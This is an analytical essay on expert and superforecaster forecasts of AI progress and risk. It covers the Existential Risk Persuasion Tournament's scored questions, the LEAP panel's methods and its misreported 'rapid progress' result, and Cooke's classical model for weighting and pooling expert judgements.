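In September 2025 FRI scored the first 38 questions to resolve and reported the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the questions were directly about AI. Three concerned scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which it did in July 2025. FRI gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

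| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. The experts clearly did better, but both groups would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

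Together, the four results probably favour the experts little more than any one of them would alone, because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four. On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that figure would be valid only if the results were independent.

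Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

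Over all 38 questions, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

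### From 2025 to 2100

FRI hoped to find early signs of whose long-run forecasts to trust, and the tournament offered two. One was skill at predicting other people's forecasts, measured by reciprocal scores. Hadshar reports that participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. The top fifth of AI experts by this measure put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. The top fifth of superforecasters put it at 0.088%, against 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole.

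But the top fifth of the AI experts was five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other at length. The two groups predicted the experts equally well. An expert who wrongly assumes that others share her fears will also get a low reciprocal score, which is evidence about her judgment of people but little evidence about AI.

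The other sign was accuracy on the questions that had resolved. FRI found that the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about each long-run risk were close to zero, and none were statistically significant. Karger had expected an unclear result like this a year earlier, because people who disagreed about long-run risk had made such similar short-run forecasts.

Short-run accuracy could still be related to forecasts of risk, even though the measured correlation is near zero. Participants were similar in skill, and 38 questions measure skill only roughly, so the measured correlation would understate any real relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. The result does rule out a strong link, so we can't simply argue that the best short-run forecasters have shown the risk to be high or low.

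The experts' better record on AI only partly supports their long-run forecasts. It is evidence about how fast AI will advance, but extinction also depends on whether advanced systems will have dangerous goals, whether governments will respond, and how hard it is to kill everyone. None of the four AI questions covered these factors. An organiser could reasonably give the experts more weight on AI capabilities in 2030 and still have no basis for choosing between the extinction forecasts of 0.38% and 3%.

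More questions resolve in 2030, but the most important ones, about AI catastrophe, will provide the least evidence about which group forecasts better. The superforecasters gave a 99.99% probability that no AI catastrophe would happen by then, and the experts gave 99.65%. If none happens, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by only 1.003 to 1. If none happens by 2050, it will favour them by only about 1.04 to 1.

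Questions about progress can separate the groups better. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent machines, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a probability of 1% and the experts 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by nine to one, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by about 1.09 to one. But the superforecasters told FRI that AGI by 2070 would raise their probability of extinction by 2100 to only 1%, a third of the experts' original estimate.

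## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and its "rapid progress" question

FRI's tournament recorded what its participants thought about AI in 2022. In June 2025 it launched LEAP, which surveys a larger group about AI roughly once a month and is planned to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel and reports on its first three survey waves. FRI can track how views change because the same people answer repeatedly, and it can score part of the answers within months because some questions have short deadlines. But FRI's report misdescribed the result of one question in the first wave, and that result was the closest thing in the report to a forecast of whether AI will transform the world by 2030.

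### Who answers and what FRI pays them

By November 2025, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public had completed at least one survey. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Twenty of those in industry worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Some panellists skip questions on which they have inside information, so a few of the people with the most to gain from an outcome don't forecast it.

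FRI drew on pools totalling about 4,000 people, and 280 of them, or 7%, completed a survey. Invitees also recommended 172 others. About 28% of the people who answered had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people FRI first set out to reach, and 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18%. FRI corrects for this by giving more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups, and finds that the weights hardly change the results. Weighting can't correct for differences that FRI doesn't measure. If economists who are optimistic about AI are more willing to answer than other economists of the same age and experience, the panel will still be too optimistic.

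Experts receive $2,000 for a year of twelve surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters receive $83 per survey and members of the public $8. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90, so experts earned about $227 an hour and superforecasters $56. The true rates are probably lower, because the timer stops when a panellist leaves the page to look something up.

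On top of the fee, FRI promised ten $200 prizes for the best written explanations in the first wave. A mixture of people and language models now judges the explanations, and FRI keeps the criteria secret so that panellists can't tailor their writing to them. It also promises prizes for accuracy, but Murphy and colleagues leave the full formula for later. They acknowledge that large prizes for the top performers can tempt people to exaggerate. Until FRI publishes the formula, nobody outside the institute can work out whether an honest forecast is a panellist's best choice. The fee does seem to encourage effort, as experts wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in three waves.

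### Probabilities, percentiles and best guesses

For an event that either happens or doesn't, such as AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, panellists give a probability, which FRI scores with the Brier score. For most quantities, they give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A panellist's 25th percentile is the value she thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and the other two work the same way. For the remaining quantities, they give a single best guess, which FRI scores by its squared error.

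The rule for percentiles penalises forecasts that are too high and too low at rates that depend on the percentile. For the 25th percentile, the penalty is 0.75 for each point the forecast is too high and 0.25 for each point it is too low. Suppose a panellist has written 9% and is considering 10%. The change reduces her penalty by 0.25 if the outcome is higher and increases it by 0.75 if the outcome is lower. These effects balance when she thinks a higher outcome is three times as likely as a lower one, which means that 25% of her probability lies below her forecast. For the 75th percentile, the two rates are swapped. For the 50th, they are equal, so her best answer is the median, with half of her probability on each side.

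Squared error, by contrast, rewards a forecast of the average. The median and the average are close when a panellist's beliefs form a single hump, but they can be far apart when she thinks the outcome will be near one of two widely separated values.

Here are some of the first results, as the median of the experts' central forecasts:

| Quantity | Level when FRI asked | Median expert's forecast for 2030 |
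|---|---|---|
| US work hours in which people use generative AI | 2% (later revised to about 4%) | 18% |
| US electricity that AI uses | 1% | 7% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.3% | 20% |
| US adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 19% | 75% |
| Global private investment in AI | $130 billion | $260 billion |

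The public expected less AI progress than the experts on most questions, for example 10% of work hours and 50% on FrontierMath. Superforecasters' forecasts were close to the experts' but a little lower overall. Forecasts hardly differed among the four professions.

The first row shows how much a forecast can depend on the background figures the organiser gives with the question. Panellists saw a starting level of 2%, from an early version of a study, but the later version implies about 4%. Someone who expected a ninefold rise would have forecast 18% from the first figure and 37% from the second.

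### How much of the spread is disagreement

The median doesn't show how unsure each expert is or how much the experts disagree with each other. To separate uncertainty from disagreement, Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each expert's percentiles and mix the curves into one distribution for the whole panel. The variance of that mixture, the usual measure of spread, is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means.

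Suppose one expert's forecast for AI-assisted work hours has a mean of 10% and another's has a mean of 30%, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. Each forecast then has a variance of 10 × 10 = 100. The two means each lie 10 points from their average of 20%, which adds another 100. Half of the total variance of 200 therefore comes from the experts' own uncertainty and half from the disagreement between them.

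Across all the LEAP questions where panellists could express uncertainty, the split was almost as even, with 49% of the variation coming from forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. On the question about work hours, uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 53% for 2030. The total standard deviation grew from 5.7 points for 2025 to 22 for 2030, so the experts were less sure about the later year and also disagreed more about it.

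A panel whose members all agreed on the same central forecast would therefore still be very unsure. But the split between uncertainty and disagreement depends on how well experts judge their own ignorance. If every expert's range were half as wide as it should be, doubling the ranges would quadruple the variance they contribute, and the split would become 79% uncertainty and 21% disagreement. Some of the measured disagreement is also misunderstanding. FRI had to drop a question about AI in schools because forecasters had read it in opposite ways, and smaller misreadings presumably remain in the questions it kept.

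### A share of votes reported as a chance

In the first wave, FRI gave panellists three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the "moderate" scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs that take up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the "rapid" scenario, AI can surpass the best human minds. No freelance programmer can outperform it, and a single system can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, adapt it for the cinema and negotiate the contracts. The scenarios describe what AI can do cheaply and reliably, whether or not people use it.

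FRI then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists" would say at the end of 2030 that each description best matched progress. The experts' average answers were 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". The report presented the 23% for "rapid" as a "23% chance" that the world would most closely match that scenario.

Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that this was not what FRI had asked. A pseudonymous writer on the same forum, titotal, then explained why the difference mattered. A panellist's answer to the actual question depends on what she expects of both AI and the panel.

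Take a panellist who thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. She expects 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if it is. She also expects 20% to say so if it isn't, because some people are easily impressed. The average share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 20.7% + 15.4% = 36.1%.

The table shows how three possible answers would fare, with errors in percentage points.

| Her answer | Error if progress is rapid | Error if it isn't | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
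|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | 0 | 1,127 | 16.1 |
| 23% | 67 | 3 | 1,039 | 17.7 |
| 36% | 54 | 16 | 868 | 24.7 |

She thinks the share will be either 20% or 90%, so she doesn't expect it to be 23% or 36%. According to titotal, FRI scores this question by squared error, under which her best answer is 36%. (The post gives 35%, because its head counts don't quite match its percentages.) Under absolute error her best answer would be 20%, since raising it by one point would increase her error by a point with a probability of 77% and reduce it by a point with a probability of 23%. Her belief of 23% is not the best answer under either rule.

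A footnote in the report described yet another question, about the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. If that means the scenario chosen by the most panellists, this panellist's answer would be 23% after all. When progress isn't rapid, only 20% of the panel say it is, so one of the other two scenarios must get at least 40% and win. Her answer would differ from 23% only if she thought the panel as a whole might choose wrongly. If she gave it a one in ten chance of being wrong, whether or not progress was rapid, her answer would be 28%.

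The error can run in either direction, and it can be large. Working backwards from the published 23% gives the average belief that would produce it, if every expert answered the question as written and had the same expectations about the panel:

| Share expected to say "rapid" if it is | Share expected to say "rapid" if it isn't | Belief that makes 23% the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
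| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Only the first row, where the panel is infallible and unanimous, gives the figure in the original report. FRI could have done this conversion properly if it had also asked panellists for the two shares.

The conversion also assumes that panellists noticed they were being asked for a share of votes. The question and its three scenarios fill three and a half pages, with no reminder of this at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted in a forum comment that he had answered the wrong question. titotal argues that if FRI's own researchers mixed up the versions, many respondents probably did too, and that the result will therefore always need a caveat. That seems right for anyone who wants a probability, because the result probably mixes predictions of the vote share with direct estimates of the chance of rapid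 progress, in unknown proportions.

Still, 23% would be the best answer for someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not only if she expected fewer than half of her colleagues to recognise it when it came. So the result fits Murphy and colleagues' broader claim that most of the panel rejects the timelines of AI company leaders, who have predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. But it can't support finer claims, such as that the experts' average probability is 23% rather than 10%.

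### What FRI said in defence

FRI corrected its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, and the three passages in the paper that described the result. In the new wording, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The institute did defend the question itself, mainly because it wants to score the panel. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress has been rapid, so there may be no agreed way to score a forecast of "rapid progress", but a forecast of the vote can be checked against the count. Ezra Karger also argued that the wording separates a panellist's own views from those of the panel. If a stubborn panellist, Bob, will call progress "rapid" whatever happens, the institute can still learn something by paying him to predict what his peers will say.

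titotal replies that one number can't separate a panellist's forecast of AI progress from their forecast of how the panel will judge it. A panellist may answer 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not and the panel will recognise it, or because they think the panel will answer at random, whatever AI does. A commenter on the post also argued, in FRI's favour, that researchers often ask people about others' opinions because it makes them more willing to be candid. This would help with embarrassing beliefs, but it's less clear that AI experts are embarrassed to forecast slow or rapid progress when their answers are anonymous and averaged.

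Karger also defended the report by noting that this was one question out of 18, and that the report has five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that the rest of the results stand, but points out that only a handful of the questions concern AI progress in general, and that readers pull single numbers out of long reports.

The proposed repair is to ask panellists for their own probability of each scenario and add questions that FRI can score, such as the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, or the share of the panel that would agree if progress really were rapid. This would make a long survey longer. But FRI was already willing to ask for beliefs it couldn't score. In the same wave, it asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where a leading brand of windscreen wipers rates 5 and the rise of humans 10. It told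 panellists that it would never resolve the question and offered the prizes for explanations instead.

### No room for a slower future

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves, and correcting the report's wording doesn't address that objection. Even the slowest of the three assumes a good deal of progress, including household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though slowly and with occasional help. Bouchard thought this scenario had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening by 2030. To show that this view wasn't eccentric, Bouchard cited the median Metaculus forecast of mid-2032 for a reliable household robot, and an optimistic Morgan Stanley analyst who expected one in about a decade.

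FRI's instructions ask for the best match, so a panellist who expects stagnation can still choose "slow". A large share for "slow" therefore doesn't mean that anyone expects the dishwasher-loading robots in that scenario. But the scale may influence people who have no firm view, because they may infer from the lowest option that experts regard such robots as the pessimistic case. Murphy and colleagues made "slow" easier to misread by summarising it as a plateau close to current abilities, when the scenario's text describes more progress than that.

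Nobody can tell from one version of a question how much the options affected the answers. FRI could test this by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario, in which AI barely improves, and comparing the probabilities that the two halves give "rapid". Zihlmann's work suggests that the probability would be lower with four scenarios even if nobody's beliefs changed, because an equal split among the options would drop from 33% to 25%. If it were much lower, the original 23% would partly reflect the number of options. A fourth scenario would add to the reading, though, and panellists already had three and a half pages.

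AI software has since moved quickly towards what the scenarios describe, so Bouchard's objection is strongest when applied to robots. But the objection is to the design of the scale, so it would hold even if progress turned out to be fast.

### Letting a later panel decide

The "rapid progress" question is one of several that FRI will settle by asking the panel. In later surveys, FRI asked what share of the panel would call certain weaknesses of AI serious in 2030, such as made-up facts or a lack of long-term memory, and what share would say that certain obstacles had slowed AI adoption. Forecasting a share is less likely to mislead readers here, since they would expect the panel to disagree about what counts as serious. For quantities without good statistics, FRI plans to ask panellists on the closing date for their best estimate of the true value, and to score the earlier forecasts against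 that.

A vote has the advantage that it will happen, but its outcome depends on who votes and why. Panellists read in the "rapid progress" question that the panel was 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, but the 339 experts at launch were 22% computer scientists and 20% economists. FRI promises to recruit a panel with the stated make-up if the real one differs significantly in 2030, so a forecaster predicting the vote share has to guess which experts will vote as well as what AI will do. FRI also expects to reward the closing estimates with a method that compares panellists with each other, such as reciprocal scoring, which would give a dissenter a reason to vote with the majority.

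FRI avoided the confusion between shares and probabilities when it returned to the subject in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. It asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and for the year this would happen if it did. To meet the definition, a commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Reaching a majority is an event, so a probability is the right kind of answer, but panellists still have to forecast the panel's judgement as well as AI's progress.

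FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's probability as 80% and the median year as 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047. The years apply only if the vote ever goes that way, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. An expert with these forecasts reaches 50% overall when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. This date is approximate because medians from different people don't combine exactly. The seven-year difference may not matter much for a forecast this vague, but newspapers often report the conditional date alone.

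Summaries of the panel's results continue to draw objections. In February 2026 FRI published the panel's answers to a question about when AI would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that FRI's blog post made the superforecasters sound bullish and that the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment again has a commercial interest, but its complaint is much like the one about the 23%. In both cases the summary, which is what most people read, overstated what the panel had said.

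### The forecasts so far

FRI has published few comparisons between the panel's forecasts and what happened. The clearest concern benchmarks, and AI did better than the panel expected.

In the panel's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, FRI asked for the best score that any AI system would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the experts' median for 2030. The question counts the best score, so it can't now resolve below 33%, even if the benchmark's organisers replace the problems with harder ones.

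The miss is smaller than it looks, because the set has only 15 hard problems and the experts' 14% amounted to about two of them. A reader pointed out beneath FRI's post that the best models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one, and that GPT-5.2 solved five. A system that solves a third of such problems in the long run would solve between two and eight in a set of 15 about 95% of the time. Luck also raises the best score, since many systems try the same few problems and only the top score counts. The forecast was too low, but the result is weak evidence about how much AI had improved.

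The second comparison is with METR's estimate of the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. When the eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. FRI asked what this length would be by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

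On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was 91% of the median expert's forecast and above the public's, with more than seven months of the year left. The forecasts could still prove accurate, but only if the record hardly moved for the rest of 2026. Some panellists may have answered after METR's update, in which case those who answered earlier had expected even less.

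METR also reports the length of task that models complete half of the time, which is much longer. Comparing these forecasts with that figure would make the panel look badly wrong, because the panel answered a different question.

Respondents in the same wave also forecast when AI would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the experts' two medians imply that the record would double only about once every three years after 2026. According to METR's updates, it had just doubled in less than three weeks. One jump is a poor guide to the trend, and reliability on longer tasks may be harder to achieve, but the experts seem to have expected a sharp slowdown.

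The panel's 75% FrontierMath forecast for 2030 covers the first three tiers of problems as they stood in April 2025, and excludes the fourth and hardest tier. If Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, changes the problems in those three tiers, FRI has promised to try to have models tested on the original set. Readers can compare a 2026 headline about FrontierMath with the forecast only after checking which tiers and version it describes.

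These misses are all in the same direction as those on the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, and they probably share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models. We can infer little from them about the panel's forecasts of work, electricity or driverless taxis, where outcomes also depend on companies, regulators and customers. The panel's ninth wave, described in FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, included a mixture of such questions, covering catastrophes, losses from cybercrime and the date when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.

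Nine months after the first wave, FRI repeated the question about AI's impact by 2040, and the average answers rose slightly. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-point scale and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A level of 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. About a quarter of participants moved by more than one point, 15% up and 11% down, so the averages hide larger individual changes that mostly cancelled out. Some of those people will have changed their minds about AI, and others may have picked a different number for the same belief.

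## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Once some of a panel's questions have resolved, the organiser can use the results to decide whose other forecasts to trust. The best-known method is the classical model of structured expert judgement, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. The experts answer the questions the organiser cares about, along with test questions from the same field. They don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analyst does or soon will.

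### From quartiles to a weight

For each test question, an expert gives a few percentiles of her forecast. Suppose a panel asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th, as LEAP does. They divide the possible outcomes into four bins, and if she is well calibrated, about a quarter of the outcomes will fall in each. On 20 resolved questions about AI progress, one expert's outcomes might look like this:

| Where the outcome fell | Expected | Actual | Contribution to relative information |
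|---|---|---|---|
| Below her 25th percentile | 5 | 2 | −0.092 |
| Between her 25th and 50th | 5 | 3 | −0.077 |
| Between her 50th and 75th | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Above her 75th percentile | 5 | 10 | 0.347 |

Each bin's contribution is the actual share of outcomes in the bin, multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of that share to the expected 25%. The contributions add up to the relative information, 0.178, which would be zero if the actual shares matched the expected ones exactly. Multiplying it by twice the number of questions gives a test statistic of 7.1. If the expert were perfectly calibrated and the questions independent, a statistic at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, based on the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of bins). That probability, the p-value, is her calibration score.

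Half of the outcomes were above her 75th percentile, where she expected only a quarter, so she has tended to underestimate AI progress. The score doesn't depend on the direction of the error, so an expert with counts of 10, 5, 3 and 2, who overestimated progress, would also score 0.07.

The information score is higher for narrower forecasts. The analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the outcome, extends it by 10% at each end, and measures how much more concentrated the expert's forecast is than an even spread over that range. Suppose the extended range for a benchmark score is 0 to 100. Quartiles of 25, 50 and 75 score 0 because they match an even spread. Quartiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 0.22, and 45, 50 and 55 score 0.51.

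An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her average information score. If the expert in the table has an information score of 0.51, her product is about 0.035. A colleague with a calibration score of 0.5 and an information score of 0.22 has a product of 0.11, and gets about three-quarters of the weight when the analyst averages their forecasts. The analyst gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, chosen so that the combined forecast scores best on the test questions.

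Calibration usually affects an expert's weight far more than information does. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that the best expert's calibration score in a study was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. A twofold difference in information scores is notable.

### What the weights reward

Cooke showed that, with the cut-off, the weights have a long-run version of the Brier score's incentive for honesty. As the number of questions grows, an expert who wants the most weight does best to state percentiles that match the frequencies she expects across the whole set. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the scheme also gives her a reason to be honest on each question.

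Weighting experts this way doesn't always reward honest answers. An expert facing 20 questions could give absurdly low quartiles on five, so that the outcomes are sure to fall in the top bin, and absurdly high ones on another five, so that they fall in the bottom bin. On five more, she could put her 25th percentile far too low and her median far too high, so that the outcomes fall in the second bin, and she could fill the third bin in a similar way. Her counts would be 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a perfect calibration score, and her bunched quartiles would also get a high information score. An analyst who interviewed her would notice, but her strategy might go undetected in an online survey.

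Cooke (2008) replies in *Response to discussants* that rewarding individual answers and building an accurate combined forecast are different goals. In his example, two experts each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days, using ten values from 5% to 95% equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains every time she says more than 50% and never when she says less. Her calibration is very poor, but her average Brier score is better, at 0.08 compared with 0.17 for the first expert.

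Cooke uses this example to warn about scoring forecasts one at a time, but it also shows a weakness in his own method. The second expert knows whether it will rain but states her probabilities too cautiously. The classical model would give her almost no weight, although anyone who knew her record could turn her probabilities into perfect forecasts.

### Whether the weights beat a plain average

The obvious alternative is to give all experts equal weight. Cooke's weights nearly always perform better on the questions used to set them, so a fair comparison has to use other questions. Clemen left out one test question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and forecast the missing one. The weighted combination performed better than equal weighting in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance.

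Cooke objects that leaving out a question when setting the weights favours whoever got that question wrong. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of heads, another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads. The experts deserve equal weight. But if the analyst leaves out one tail, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Whichever toss is left out, its actual result gets the same 32%. When Cooke split the questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other, his weights did better in 20 of 26 comparisons.

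Colson and Cooke calculated the weights from 80% of each study's test questions, scored the weighted combination on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted combination scored better than the plain average in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and the weighted combination scored better in 42. Most of the gain came from narrower forecasts. The weighted combination was slightly worse calibrated than the plain average, with a mean score of 0.43 against 0.54.

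Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just noise, by shuffling answers at random among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration was in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if skill made no difference.

Cooke wrote or co-wrote much of this evidence, and the winning margin is calculated with his own measure, calibration times information. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises this objection to earlier comparisons. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) provides a partial check by judging simulated panels with a proper score for percentiles, like the one FRI uses. Cooke's weights with the cut-off ranged from 6% better than equal weights to 1% worse. Without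 the cut-off, they were 16 to 19% better.

### Few questions, and fewer experts

Most studies use about ten test questions, which is few for measuring an expert's calibration. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Ten questions can still expose gross overconfidence. A well-calibrated expert would have five or more of ten outcomes fall outside her 90% ranges only about once in 600 times. About three-quarters of the 530 experts would fail the calibration test at the usual 5% level, though the expert with 10 of 20 outcomes in her top bin would pass.

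The weights also tend to fall on one or two people. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Only eight experts received any weight, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights. They also find that the method gains most when one expert is clearly good enough to receive all the weight.

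An organiser could lower the cut-off so that everyone keeps some weight. Cooke says that Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these studies, prefers this approach. It departs from the theory about honest reporting, but Cooke concedes that it has worked well, and Calleo's simulations also suggest that it does.

### Has anyone used it for AI?

Few, if any, published studies of AI risk or AI progress seem to use Cooke's weights. Studies of AI risk usually select or check their experts in other ways. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, required at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives its experts simple calibration exercises and has superforecasters question their reasoning. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists calibration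 against known outcomes as a key unsolved problem and notes that suitable experts are scarce and elicitation is expensive.

A panel like LEAP could try the method with little extra work, because its members already give quartiles and some of its questions resolve within months. However, Cooke and colleagues advise against sending questionnaires to large groups and prefer interviews or supervised meetings. The analyst would also need test questions similar to the forecasts being weighted. Benchmark scores are easy to check, but predicting them is very different from estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and in the 2022 tournament there was almost no link between short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts of risk.

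### Correcting the numbers with a curve

An analyst can keep every expert and correct their numbers instead of deciding whom to trust. For the expert in the table, 10 of 20 outcomes fell below her stated 75th percentile, so the analyst treats that number as her median. Five fell below her stated median, so the analyst treats that number as her 25th percentile.

For yes-or-no questions, a common method is to fit a curve to the forecaster's record:

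corrected odds = A × (stated odds)^b.

A shifts all the forecasts up or down, and b moves them away from 50% or toward it. If A is 2 and b is 1, a forecast of 20% becomes 33% and one of 2% becomes about 4%. If A is 1 and b is 2, 70% becomes 84% and 20% becomes 6%. The analyst picks the values of A and b that would have given the past forecasts the best score. For Cooke's second rain expert, b would be very large, and the corrected forecasts would be nearly perfect.

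Fitting this correction requires a record with both successes and failures. The four resolved AI questions from the 2022 tournament all turned out in favour of fast progress, so a shift fitted to them alone would be infinite and turn every forecast into 100%. An analyst can prevent this by starting from the assumption that no correction is needed and letting the record move A and b only gradually. With four questions, the size of the correction would then depend mostly on how much weight the analyst gave that assumption.

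Zihlmann's correction for drift toward a default answer changes the question, so it doesn't need a track record, but it can't correct a forecaster's mistaken beliefs about the world.

### Averaging calibrated forecasts

Pooling combines the forecasts without assessing the forecasters. The usual method for probabilities is to average them, but the average can be miscalibrated even when each forecaster is calibrated. Suppose two perfectly calibrated forecasters each say either 80% or 20% about events that happen half the time, and they rely on separate evidence, so their errors are independent. When both say 80%, their average is 80%, but the event happens 94% of the time, because each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by four, raising them from even to 16 to 1.

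The flaw is general. Let p₁ and p₂ be two calibrated forecasts and m their average. The covariance of a calibrated forecast with the outcome equals the forecast's own variance, because outcomes rise one for one with the forecast on average. Therefore

covariance of m with the outcome = ½ var(p₁) + ½ var(p₂) = var(m) + ¼ × average of (p₁ − p₂)².

The average m is calibrated only if the last term is zero, which happens only if the two forecasters never disagree. If they ever disagree, m is uncalibrated and, on the whole, too close to the middle.

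The analyst can correct this by stretching the average away from 50%. In the example, a b of 2 turns 80% into 94%. But if both forecasters had read the same article, their agreement would add no information and 80% would be right. Members of an AI panel read many of the same papers and benchmark results, so an analyst should stretch their average only a little.

Individual experts are also often overconfident, and averaging helps by widening the combined forecast. This may be why the plain average did well in Cooke and colleagues' studies. Its mean calibration score of 0.54 is close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated expert would average.

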